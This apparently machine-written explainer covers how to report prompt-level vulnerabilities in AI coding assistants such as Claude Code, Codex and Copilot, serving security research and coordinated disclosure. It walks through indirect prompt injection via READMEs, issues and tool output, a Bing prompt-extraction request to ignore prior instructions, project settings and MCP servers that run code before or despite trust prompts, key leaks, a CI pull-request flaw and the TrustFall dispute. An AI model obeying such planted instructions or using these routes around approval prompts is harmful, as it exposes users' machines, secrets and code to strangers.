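# Reporting and disclosing AI coding assistant vulnerabilities found through prompts

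## AI coding assistants, prompt-level testing and bug reporting

An AI coding assistant is a product in which a language model suggests code, or reads files, edits them and runs commands for a developer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Because these products act on text, a tester can look for flaws by varying the text they read, without attacking the vendor's servers or seeing any source code. This method, called prompt-level testing, sometimes reveals that an assistant leaks a password, runs a stranger's command or rewrites a file its user never mentioned.

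Most software companies have a routine for handling vulnerability reports. It developed around errors in code, where someone finds a faulty line, an engineer corrects it, and users install the correction. Flaws that testers find through prompts don't fully fit this routine, in part because of how an assistant handles a single request.

### One request, step by step

A language model takes in text and puts out text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs tools and asks the user for permission. Anthropic says of its own product, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

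In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) traces a small request through Codex. The user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a project.

1. The harness collects general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, standing instructions from several files, and the name of the current folder. The user's sentence goes last.
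2. OpenAI's server turns this package into one prompt and converts it into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model works with.
3. The model produces further tokens. They spell out either a closing message to the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something. Here the model requests a command that prints README.md.
4. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the prompt.
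5. The longer prompt goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message.

The model's request must pass a permission check before it runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual preset lets Codex read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking. Codex must get approval before it edits anything outside that folder or runs a command that needs the network.

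One sentence from the user can set off many rounds of this. For the request "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists these steps: running the tests, reading the error output, searching for the relevant source files, reading them, making an edit, and running the tests again. The assistant adds each result to the prompt. A file or error message may have been written by the user, a colleague, or a stranger whose contribution someone accepted years ago, so by the end the prompt contains text from people the user would trust to very different degrees.

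### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a bug-fixing assistant as a model *F* that evaluates *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *p* is the developer's task, *d* is outside material and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Here *p* tells the model to inspect a bug report and fix the problems in it, and *d* is the report. Anyone who can file a bug report can therefore write part of the model's input, and an instruction inside *d* reaches the model by the same route as the real task.

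Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's values separately, so it never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no separate category of "instruction" for a safeguard to protect.

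Harness makers label the text they send to the model. Codex gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and VS Code sends system messages, user prompts and tool output in separate fields. But GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the service behind the editor combines these fields into a single text prompt, so the model receives the labels as more text. Training can make a model more likely to give some labels more weight than others, but can't guarantee that it will. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary". GitHub's researcher found that tool output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2025. Newer models may resist better,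 though Anthropic still tells Claude Code's users that no system is completely immune.

David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), goes further and claims a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible, because the model maps instructions and data into the same vector space. The claim covers only architectures without an enforced separation between the two, and it gives no estimate of how often any particular attack works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is more reserved. It treats separation as an open research problem, "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. A vendor will therefore already know that a model can follow text it should have treated as data, but may well not know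 what the harness then allowed to happen.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the product's own. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by asking it to ignore them and repeat the text above. This was a mild case that harmed no other users.

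In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the assistant will read later. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model complies, although the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. For a coding assistant, the equivalent of the CV is a source file, a web page or an issue (an entry in a project's public list of bugs and requests).

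A jailbreak makes a model produce content that its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a user might get a chatbot to recite a copyrighted novel word for word, which changes nothing on the user's computer. Eddings (2026), writing in *0DIN Expands* for a bounty programme that pays for flaws in many companies' AI products, distinguishes what a model says from what it does. An injected instruction that makes an assistant send out a file falls into the second category.

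People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. 0DIN itself uses "prompt injection" for malicious instructions in both user prompts and outside data, and IBM's explanation includes making a chatbot ignore its guardrails, which others would call a jailbreak. A report is clearer when it states who wrote the instructions, where the assistant read them and what happened next. The label also doesn't determine whether the finding is a security flaw. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) does not count the ability to inject part of a prompt as a vulnerability in itself.

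### Trust prompts, approval prompts and MCP

Because the model may follow instructions from the wrong author, the harness leaves certain decisions to the user. When the user opens a folder, a trust prompt appears that covers the whole project. Project settings can start programs, so the harness limits what it loads or does until the user confirms that they trust the source. Until then, Claude Code does not use some of the project's content, including its list of pre-approved actions. VS Code opens an untrusted folder in a restricted mode that disables agents, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. In some configurations, Codex has read-only access.

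An approval prompt covers one command, edit or tool call. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve file edits and most commands, while harmless commands such as listing a folder run without approval. Recent versions, however, start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in Auto mode, where a separate model reviews most actions and blocks those it judges unsafe, usually without consulting the user. Codex offers an optional automatic reviewer. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that one VS Code setting removes confirmation prompts in every workspace. People who do see the prompts get tired of them, and Microsoft lists this approval fatigue among the method's limits. Whether planted text leads to an approval prompt or to an action the user is never asked about can therefore depend on the session.

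A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a running command can reach, whether or not anyone approved the command. Without one, approving a command can grant more access than users expect. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, a shell command the user has approved can write anywhere the user's own account can.

Assistants also use systems beyond the user's machine, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and the current specification dates from 28 July 2026. An MCP server is a program that supplies tools, such as a tool that reads a team's bug list or queries its database. The harness adds the tools' definitions to the prompt, some only when the model needs them, and also adds whatever the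 tools return.

MCP matters to testers because it supplies text to the assistant and also enables what the official Model Context Protocol documentation calls "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". A local server is a process that the harness starts using a command in a configuration file, which can be inside the project. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks separately before it starts such a server. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* explains that VS Code can start a project's servers without asking again once the user has trusted the project. Bolin adds that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so MCP tools must enforce their own limits.

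### The life of an ordinary bug

GitHub's account of VS Code describes a conventional software bug that shows how the reporting routine works. Copilot's tool for fetching web pages asked for confirmation before contacting an unfamiliar site, but not for a short list of trusted domains. The code checked addresses against the list with a text pattern instead of parsing them properly, so it treated some addresses on outside sites as trusted. An attacker could use this to receive a secret from the user's machine without the user seeing a confirmation request.

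GitHub's own researcher found the error and worked on it with the VS Code team. If an outsider had found it, they would usually have started by reporting it privately to the vendor, giving the affected version, the steps to reproduce the fault and what an attacker could gain. The vendor's staff then triage the report by repeating the steps and deciding whether it is valid, new, in scope and urgent. After that, engineers write a fix. In this case, they detached the fetching tool from the list of trusted domains and made it require confirmation before opening any new address.

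A flaw in software that other people must update will normally receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for that one vulnerability. The CVE Program authorises organisations, many of them software vendors, to issue the numbers. CVE-2025-68664, for instance, refers to a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, that let attackers extract secrets. A company's security staff can use the number to recognise the same flaw in a scanner's output, a news item and a supplier's letter.

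The advisory is the public notice that explains the flaw. It usually lists the affected versions, the severity, the fixed version and the person who found the flaw, and it may suggest a workaround for users who cannot update yet. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and the two agree on when to disclose the flaw publicly, ideally after the fix has shipped. The finder can then publish a fuller account.

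A report may also not lead to a fix. The security company Tenable found that a file name could carry instructions into Copilot Chat. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* states that there will be no fix, because the vendor considers this a matter for Workspace Trust, VS Code's trust prompt, and not a security issue. An advisory therefore does not prove that the vendor accepted the finding, since it may come from the finder alone.

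A bug bounty pays for eligible reports under published rules. A vulnerability disclosure programme provides an address and rules for reporting, normally without payment. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) treats the two as distinct. The distinction matters to finders because the vendor may still want to hear about a flaw that earns no bounty.

### Where flaws found through prompts strain the routine

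The faulty address check gave the same answer every time, but the model's behavior was less predictable. GitHub's researcher noticed that models often did not follow planted instructions right away. VS Code had made results more consistent by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. Other products use other settings, and small changes in the surrounding text can also alter the outcome. One failed attempt to reproduce the effect during triage therefore does not refute the report, so the finder needs to show how often the effect occurs.

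The cause may also lie outside the code of the company that receives the report. VS Code works with models from several makers, including models that run on the user's computer. GitHub says these models can have trouble telling legitimate instructions from malicious data, which it describes as something VS Code "can't control". The maker of the software around the model can restrict what a misled model can do, but only the model's maker can retrain it. A CVE entry normally identifies a product and its affected versions. This format is a poor fit for a weakness in a hosted model that several products share and that its maker can change without any update on the user's machine.

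David C advises designers to assume that a model will remain open to confusion, and to limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. The fixes in GitHub's case largely followed this approach. The researcher who had leaked a secret through the fetching tool leaked it again through a built-in browser tool, which also opened outside sites without confirmation. He then found that the assistant's file edits took effect on disk before the user had reviewed them, so a planted instruction could change a settings file and start a program. Outside researchers reported the same underlying problem. VS Code's developers added confirmations for web addresses and stopped the assistant from editing files outside the project. None of these repairs made the models less likely to follow planted text, and a report that described only that tendency would not have shown the developers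 what code to correct.

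## When model behaviour counts as a security vulnerability

A flaw in an AI coding assistant is a security vulnerability if an attacker can use it to cross a security boundary in a way that harms someone else. A security boundary is a limit on access or action that the product promises to enforce, whatever text the model reads. For example, a vendor may promise that its assistant will ask before running a command. If a stranger's text can make the assistant run a command without asking, the product has failed to enforce that limit. Bad advice doesn't cross a security boundary, however much trouble it causes, because no vendor promises that its assistant will always give good advice.

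A finder should therefore be able to name the attacker, the person harmed and the boundary that failed. In May 2026 GitHub wrote that it often receives reports that describe behaviour accurately but are wrong about where the boundary lies.

This definition gives vendors a lot of power, because the less a vendor promises, the fewer of its product's flaws count as vulnerabilities. But finders don't have to accept what a vendor's staff say after receiving a report. They can quote the product's documentation, the wording of its prompts and its earlier advisories, which all show what the vendor has committed to enforcing.

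### Six cases

Suppose a developer uses an assistant whose vendor has promised that it will ask before it runs a command.

**The assistant suggests insecure code.** A developer asks for a login page, and the assistant writes one that is vulnerable to SQL injection. This may seriously harm the developer, but nobody attacked the assistant and none of its security limits failed. If the page goes live, the vulnerability is in the developer's website. It is less clear whether the assistant has a vulnerability if an attacker planted text that caused it to write the insecure code. That depends on whether the edit went through whatever review the product promises.

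Jailbreaking one's own session is not a security vulnerability, because it affects no one else and gives the user no access they weren't already entitled to. The model's maker may still want to know about it, and some programmes handle such reports separately. The same trick would be a vulnerability if it exposed another customer's files.

**A README distorts a summary.** A developer downloads a stranger's project and asks the assistant what it does. The README contains an instruction to describe the code as safe and well tested, and the assistant does so. This case has an attacker, the README's author, and a victim who may act on false information, but the attacker has gained no access to anything. The assistant was supposed to read the file and write about it, and the file influenced what it wrote. GitHub does not consider itself responsible for unexpected output from untrusted input, and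 Microsoft's severity classification requires more than influence over the prompt.

**A README leads to a command that the user approves.** This time the planted text tells the assistant to install a helper program. The assistant proposes the command, the harness displays it, and the developer approves it. The attacker now controls the machine, but this isn't a vulnerability, because the harness showed the command and waited for approval, as the vendor promised. In its security advice for Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to review suggested commands before approving them.

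The classification changes if the approval prompt misleads the user. The security company Adversa AI found that in the coding agent Grok Build, a symlink (a file-system entry that points to another file) could make a dangerous action look harmless in the approval prompt. A user misled this way hasn't agreed to what the agent actually does, so a finder should record exactly what the prompt displayed.

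**The same command runs without the required approval.** The README, the command and the damage are the same as before, but this is a vulnerability because the harness never shows the approval prompt. Claude Code had such a flaw, CVE-2025-58764, in which a command-parsing error let an untrusted command bypass the confirmation prompt. OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives the flaw a high severity score. Engineers can fix a parsing error even if the model remains susceptible to planted text.

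In Claude Code's Auto mode, a command that runs without asking the user may not break any promise from Anthropic, because approval may not have been required. Anthropic does promise that a user's explicit "ask" and "deny" rules still apply in that mode, so a command that ran despite an "ask" rule would be a much stronger finding. However, a rule that denies a network command matches the command as written, and Anthropic directs users to the sandbox if they want enforcement that doesn't depend on the wording. Someone who evades the rule by rephrasing the command has probably rediscovered a limit that Anthropic already documents.

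**Project code runs before the user answers the trust prompt.** This is also a vulnerability, because the prompt is meant to stop the project's code from running until the user agrees. Claude Code has had several such flaws, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

### CVE-2025-59536 and the Sonar findings

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project so that a team can share them. Anyone who can add files to the project can therefore write settings for everyone who opens it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Check Point used this.

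They began with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. After adding a hook to open the calculator, they started Claude Code and chose "Yes, proceed" when asked whether they trusted the folder. The calculator opened immediately. They had expected another prompt before the hook ran, because the first one mentioned executing files "with your permission".

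Anthropic responded by rewriting the warning to tell users that commands in the project's MCP configuration might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this would deter many victims, so they looked for a way to run a command before the user had agreed to anything. They found two settings that approve MCP servers in advance, and a project could include both in its own settings file. When they tried this, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before they had answered it.

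This second flaw is CVE-2025-59536. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported it on 3 September 2025, and on 22 September Anthropic implemented a fix that makes the servers wait for the user's approval. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-59536* lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version. The model had no part in the attack. The harness read a file and started a program, which a badly designed editor could also do.

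Their third finding, CVE-2026-21852, involved no code execution. A project could change the address Claude Code sent its requests to, and Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust prompt. Each request carried the user's API key, the credential that identifies a paying account, so an attacker could collect the key. Like the other, this is a vulnerability because the trust prompt failed to protect the user before they answered it, as it was supposed to.

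*Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, by Nizry at Sonar, which makes code-analysis tools, examines what Claude Code did before the trust prompt appeared. Claude Code ran Git, the program that tracks a project's history, to check the state of the files. Git's configuration can name other programs for Git to start, and a project folder can contain its own Git configuration. A malicious project could therefore get Git to start a program before the user had answered the prompt.

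Version 2.0.34 stopped running that Git command so early, but Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five others before the prompt. His first attempts to exploit them failed because Claude Code called Git in ways that made the obvious configuration options ineffective, but he eventually found an option that worked. He also found that a project could use Claude Code's settings file to specify a hook, or a script for obtaining an API key, and have it run before the prompt. Anthropic fixed both problems in version 2.0.71.

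Nizry's findings and CVE-2025-59536 are separate flaws. They cross the same boundary and do the same harm, since in each case a project runs code before the user has agreed to it, but the faulty code is different. In version 1.0.111, Anthropic changed how MCP servers start, but this did not address Git, which Nizry could still exploit in 2.0.50. The settings-file problem is closer to the CVE because it uses the same file, but it relies on settings unrelated to MCP. It also differs from the hook that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported first, which ran only after the user had agreed.

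NVD attributes CVE-2025-59536 to a bug in the trust dialog that let a project's code run before the user accepted. That description fits Nizry's findings just as well, so the confusion is understandable. He gives no CVE number for them, so anyone comparing the two accounts has to rely on mechanism and version.

Other ways to bypass the same prompt have their own identifiers. GitLab's public advisory database lists CVE-2025-65099, in which the configuration of Yarn, a package installer, could run code when Claude Code checked Yarn's version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) covers project settings that made Claude Code skip the prompt. According to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), Claude Code also relied on a Git file inside the project when deciding whether to trust the folder, without validating the file's contents. A new report is therefore not a duplicate just because an existing CVE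 has the same effect. If the finding still works in a version that contains the earlier fix, the finder should say so and explain which part of the product is at fault.

### GitHub's shared-responsibility argument

GitHub's May 2026 post argues that some harmful outcomes fall outside the definition because users choose what to trust. GitHub hosts over 600 million repositories (stored projects) and admits that not all of them are benign. It expects users to judge which ones to interact with, review code before running it, and keep their credentials and local settings secure. In GitHub's view, someone who clones a repository (copies it to their own machine) has chosen to trust its code.

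The next premise is that these attacks depend on this choice. They work only if the victim clones the malicious repository, opens the crafted file or asks an AI tool to analyse the untrusted code.

GitHub infers from this that the security boundary is the user's decision to trust the content. By this reasoning, when a user trusts an attacker's content, no GitHub control has failed and GitHub has nothing to fix. It does hedge, writing that such scenarios "generally" don't bypass its controls.

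GitHub has good reasons for this. It can't promise that every repository is safe, and a report that merely shows a malicious program behaving maliciously gives an engineer nothing to fix. But one of GitHub's examples is very broad. It covers prompt injection through content that the user chose to feed to an AI tool, because the user decided to trust that content. Read literally, this would rule out even a report about the README whose command runs without the required approval.

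GitHub avoids that result by still asking for reports of any way "to bypass an actual security control" that affects users who haven't actively trusted malicious content. A missing approval prompt is a bypass of this kind, as long as GitHub doesn't treat cloning or opening a project as trusting everything in it.

### Consent that the user did not understand

Trust prompts and VS Code's restricted mode exist because people often have a project on their machine before they trust it. CVE-2025-59536 counted as a vulnerability even though the victim had already cloned the project and started Claude Code inside it. Anthropic fixed it, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-40458* (2025) lists it with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

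Asking an assistant to analyse code is even weaker evidence of trust. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* quotes Anthropic's proposal that security teams use Claude Code to scan open-source libraries for vulnerabilities. People scan a library this way because they don't know whether it is safe. A vendor that recommends its product for such scans can't easily treat a scan as consent to whatever the code does.

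A user who clicks "yes" may not know what they have agreed to, and Anthropic has treated this as a security problem at least once. Donenfeld and Vanunu's hook ran only after they chose "Yes, proceed". Yet Anthropic published an advisory, which appears in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), conceding that the warning "did not properly document" what that answer allowed. Claude Code could then execute files in the folder without asking again, which Anthropic acknowledged may not have been clear to a user. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 8.7. Anthropic fixed it by changing the text of the warning.

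This limits GitHub's argument but doesn't refute it. The user's decision can serve as the boundary only if the product makes clear what they are deciding. If the warning is clear and the user clicks through it without reading, the vendor can reasonably say that it kept its promise. A finder who argues that consent was uninformed should therefore identify misleading wording or missing information in the prompt, because showing that people tend to press Enter is not enough.

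### Content that nobody chose

GitHub's examples mostly involve a user who picks something malicious and gives it to a tool, but an agent finds much of what it reads on its own. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to work through the open issues in their own project. The developer chose the project, but anyone with an account may have written the issues, and the developer may be using the assistant to avoid reading them all.

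A user who lets an agent read a public list hardly fits GitHub's description of a victim who must "actively seek out and engage with" the attacker's content. GitHub could reply that letting the agent read the list is also a choice, but that choice covers texts the user has never seen, and perhaps some that nobody has written yet.

The finder still has to show that a control failed. If a stranger's issue makes the agent write a misleading summary, the stranger has only influenced the output, even though the user never chose that issue. If it makes the agent send out a secret without the promised confirmation, the finder has found a vulnerability. GitHub's work on VS Code fits this distinction, because the developers fixed the faulty address check even though the user had allowed the assistant to read the planted text.

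### Pipelines with nobody to ask

The shared-responsibility argument is weakest for continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds and tests proposed changes to a project. Some teams also run an assistant in CI, for instance to review each change. On a public project, a stranger can submit a change, known as a pull request. Claude Code shows its trust prompt only in interactive sessions, and CI jobs are not interactive, so nobody is asked whether they trust the stranger's files.

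Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code on GitHub pull requests and issues, had a flaw in how it loaded MCP servers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751*, the action fetched the pull request's files, read the MCP configuration among them and enabled every server listed there. An outsider could define a server in a pull request and have it run on the CI machine, where it could read the keys and tokens available to the job. The attack worked only if a privileged user or an automatic trigger started the action on that pull request.

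According to the timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February. The next day a bot on HackerOne, the platform that received the report, classed it as a configuration issue for the customer to fix, not a vulnerability. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day. Anthropic later rated the flaw as medium severity and confirmed on 24 March that it had released a fix. The action now takes its configuration from the branch the pull request would change, so it ignores the stranger's version. NVD and OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) give 1.0.74 as the fixed version, while Tenable gives 1.0.78.

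GitHub's principles could have supported the bot's decision. The project's maintainers had installed the action and decided when it would run, and GitHub makes users responsible for configuring their own environment. But the maintainers had not accepted the pull request, and may have been running the action to help them decide whether to accept it. They also had not chosen to enable every MCP server, since the action did that unconditionally. The outsider crossed a boundary that the maintainers had good reason to rely on, because submitting a change for review doesn't entitle anyone to read the project's secrets.

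### The TrustFall dispute

In the same month as GitHub's post, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) raised the question of informed consent about four command-line assistants. In Adversa's demonstration, a malicious project defines an MCP server and includes a setting that approves it in advance. When the developer opens the project and presses Enter to accept the trust prompt, the harness starts the server with all of the developer's rights and no sandbox. The server can read the developer's keys and the source code of their other projects.

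As with CVE-2025-59536, the attack can work without fooling the model or having it make any tool calls. Adversa also describes a variant in which the project approves particular tool calls in advance. In that variant, the model must decide to make the call, but the user still isn't asked again.

Adversa's researcher, Rony Utevsky, studied Claude Code 2.1.129 most closely and then tried the same attack on Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It worked on all four. The products differed in what they told the user beforehand:

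| Assistant | Does the trust prompt mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code told users more. Its prompt warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and let them trust the folder with MCP switched off. The newer prompt asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and says that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

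Anthropic declined the report. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* summarises its position that accepting the prompt is consent to everything the project ships, including MCP definitions, and that the boundary is working as intended when code runs afterwards. Anthropic didn't respond to the outlet's request for comment before publication, so the fuller version of its reasoning comes from Adversa. According to Adversa, Anthropic distinguished TrustFall from CVE-2025-59536 because the earlier flaw violated the boundary by running code before the user had accepted the prompt, whereas TrustFall runs it afterwards.

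Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users can't tell what they are agreeing to. It points out that if a project tries to switch off permission checks for Claude's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. A project that approves its own MCP servers triggers no second warning, even though those servers start at once, without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them. In its view, the lack of a similar warning on the other doesn't mean a boundary is missing.

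SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* is sympathetic to Adversa and calls it debatable whether uninformed consent is legal consent, but doesn't pursue the legal point. In Adversa's account of the attack, the developer clones the malicious repository, whereas SecurityWeek says Claude Code finds and downloads it by itself, which would make this a case of content that nobody chose.

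Anthropic is right that TrustFall doesn't cross the boundary that CVE-2025-59536 crossed. But its September 2025 advisory set a further standard, that the prompt must make clear what accepting it allows. The current wording does better by that standard than the wording Anthropic withdrew in 2025, because it includes a plain statement that Claude Code will execute files. It does worse than the version in between, which mentioned MCP and let the user refuse it. "Files here" also suggests that access is limited to the folder, but an MCP server's access isn't. A finder could fairly argue that this repeats the 2025 fault. Anthropic could answer that it has disclosed execution and needn't list every form of it.

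The argument is much weaker against Gemini CLI, whose prompt warns about MCP and names the servers it is about to start. A name may not reveal much, since an attacker can call a server "linter", but the user knows that accepting will start programs. TrustFall therefore shows a risky design in four products, but it doesn't show that consent fails in the same way in each.

Adversa's claim about CI may not apply to current versions of Claude Code Action. Adversa reports that the attack works through the action without any keypress, because no prompt appears. But Anthropic had confirmed a fix for what appears to be the same route about six weeks before Adversa published on 7 May, and Adversa's table of earlier patches doesn't include that fix. The fix is in the action, so it wouldn't protect a pipeline that starts Claude Code in some other way.

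The behaviour on a developer's own machine may also have changed. TrustFall worked because a project could approve its own MCP servers. Claude Code's separate approval prompt for those servers should now interrupt the attack, except in sessions that skip the prompt. Anyone building on the finding should first check whether a project can still approve its own servers in a current version.

Other makers have defended similar behaviour in their replies to a separate report on how MCP servers start, which are collected in flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*. Anthropic said the behaviour was an explicit part of the design, and Cursor said it was by design because the user must accept the change. The reply for Gemini CLI was that it was a known issue with no fix planned in the near term. The blogger takes the similar answers as a sign of shallow thinking about threats. They are at least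 evidence of a shared convention. Adversa came to see TrustFall the same way, so it didn't pursue the finding as a separate bug with each vendor.

Adversa wants the vendors to stop project files from approving their own MCP servers, and to ask users about MCP separately, with refusal as the default. Companies that use Claude Code can already block this self-approval through centrally managed settings, which a project can't override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that he hasn't often seen the settings configured that way.

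## How vendors' bounty programmes sort reports about model behaviour

Every bug bounty programme covers certain products and excludes certain effects, so a researcher who reports a flaw that crosses a security boundary may still get no reward, even if the vendor fixes the flaw. A report can also go to a team that doesn't control the faulty code.

The large vendors generally don't reward a finder for showing only that text influenced a model, but they may reward one who shows that the product then exposed someone's data or acted without permission. They disagree about which programme should receive such a report and which flaws count as already known.

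*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why Google excluded jailbreaks when it began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI in October 2023. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and it's hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be infeasible.

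The counting problem applies to prompt injection too. Suppose ten finders each write a different README that gets an assistant to run a command without asking the user. If the programme counts the missing approval check as the flaw, it has one flaw for an engineer to fix and can tell who reported it first. Counting each prompt separately would give it ten flaws, and another with every new README that works.

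Google received more than 140 reports about its AI products in that first year. About one in six led a product team to make a change, which is close to the rate across all of Google's bounty programmes.

### The rules side by side

Vendors revise these rules often, so the table gives the date of each version. GitHub and 0DIN don't date their pages, so the table gives a month when their text was online.

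| Programme | Date of rules | What may qualify | What doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, rules for Copilot | November 2026 | Bypassing authorisation; exposing data across customers or repositories; acting without required confirmation | Influence on output alone; insecure suggestions; flaws in Copilot Chat for VS Code, which go to Microsoft |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | 7 April 2026 | Security flaws in the consumer Copilot products | Injection that affects only the attacker; system-prompt leaks; content issues |
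| Microsoft Open Source bounty | 20 October 2026 | Serious flaws in VS Code and other listed projects | Flaws that rely on non-default VS Code extensions |
| Anthropic security bounty | 7 May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code, with a working proof of concept | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
| Anthropic Model Safety bounty | 16 March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Technical flaws, which go to the security channel |
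| OpenAI Safety bounty | 25 March 2026 | Third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and causes harm | Jailbreaks; access beyond permissions, which goes to the Security bounty |
| Google AI programme | October 2025 | Changing a victim's account or data; leaking sensitive information | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues in themselves |
| 0DIN, rules for apps | April 2026 | Unauthorised reading, writing or execution in listed products | Effects on output alone, which go to 0DIN's rules for models |

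### GitHub

GitHub accepts reports about Copilot's features on GitHub's website, the Copilot CLI, and the Copilot coding agent, which works on an assigned issue in GitHub's cloud and then opens a pull request. GitHub already knows that untrusted text in issues, comments and files can influence Copilot's output, even when the user can't see the text, so it doesn't reward reports that show only this.

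A prompt-injection report may qualify if it demonstrates a concrete security impact. GitHub's examples are gaining privileges or bypassing a policy, exposing data from another customer or repository, and acting without the confirmation the product requires. The last example covers the README whose command runs without an approval prompt.

GitHub made its rules more specific during 2026. At the end of May, its *Ineligible submissions* already had the rule on prompt injection but no clauses about the coding agent, the GitHub MCP server or changes that a user accepts. By November, GitHub had published rules for all three.

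The coding agent's boundary is the environment of the repository in which it is working. GitHub expects the agent to read that repository, run its setup steps and respond to the text of issues, so steering the agent within the repository earns no bounty. An eligible report shows the agent reaching a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or getting its changes into a protected branch without the required review. Anyone, including a stranger who writes an issue, may therefore influence the agent's work but should not be able to extend its access, which GitHub's earlier argument about shared responsibility left unclear.

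GitHub's MCP server lets an assistant use GitHub with the user's credentials. To qualify for a bounty, a finder must show that the server returned data or performed an action that the user's token should not allow. GitHub treats a tool's description, including a "read-only" label, as advice to the assistant and not as access control.

This can make it unclear where to report a serious leak. Suppose a planted issue in a public project gets a developer's assistant to read a private repository and copy its contents into a public comment. The developer's token covers both repositories, so the MCP server has done what the token allows, and a report against the server would probably fail. Yet exposing data across repositories is one of the impacts that can make a Copilot report eligible. The finder has a better case against the assistant that made the calls, especially if it should have asked for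 approval first. If that assistant is the Copilot CLI, the report still goes to GitHub, but it has to argue that the assistant is at fault rather than the server. If another company makes the assistant, the report goes there.

GitHub argues that users share responsibility for changes they accept, so a finder must show that Copilot applied or executed a change without the usual confirmation.

GitHub has other exclusions that could surprise a prompt-level tester. A string in Copilot's output that looks like an access token doesn't qualify, nor does a way to get more Copilot usage than one has paid for. GitHub doesn't pay for insecure code suggestions either, although it provides an email address for reporting patterns of them. Its general rules also exclude vulnerabilities that require local access to the system, so a finder whose attack starts with a planted file should state that the attacker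 never needs access to the victim's machine.

### Microsoft and the Copilot Chat extension

Microsoft owns and maintains the Copilot Chat extension and Copilot's inline suggestions in VS Code, so GitHub sends reports about both to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant on the web, in Edge and Windows, on phones, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. It doesn't list VS Code, so it is the wrong programme for these reports despite its name.

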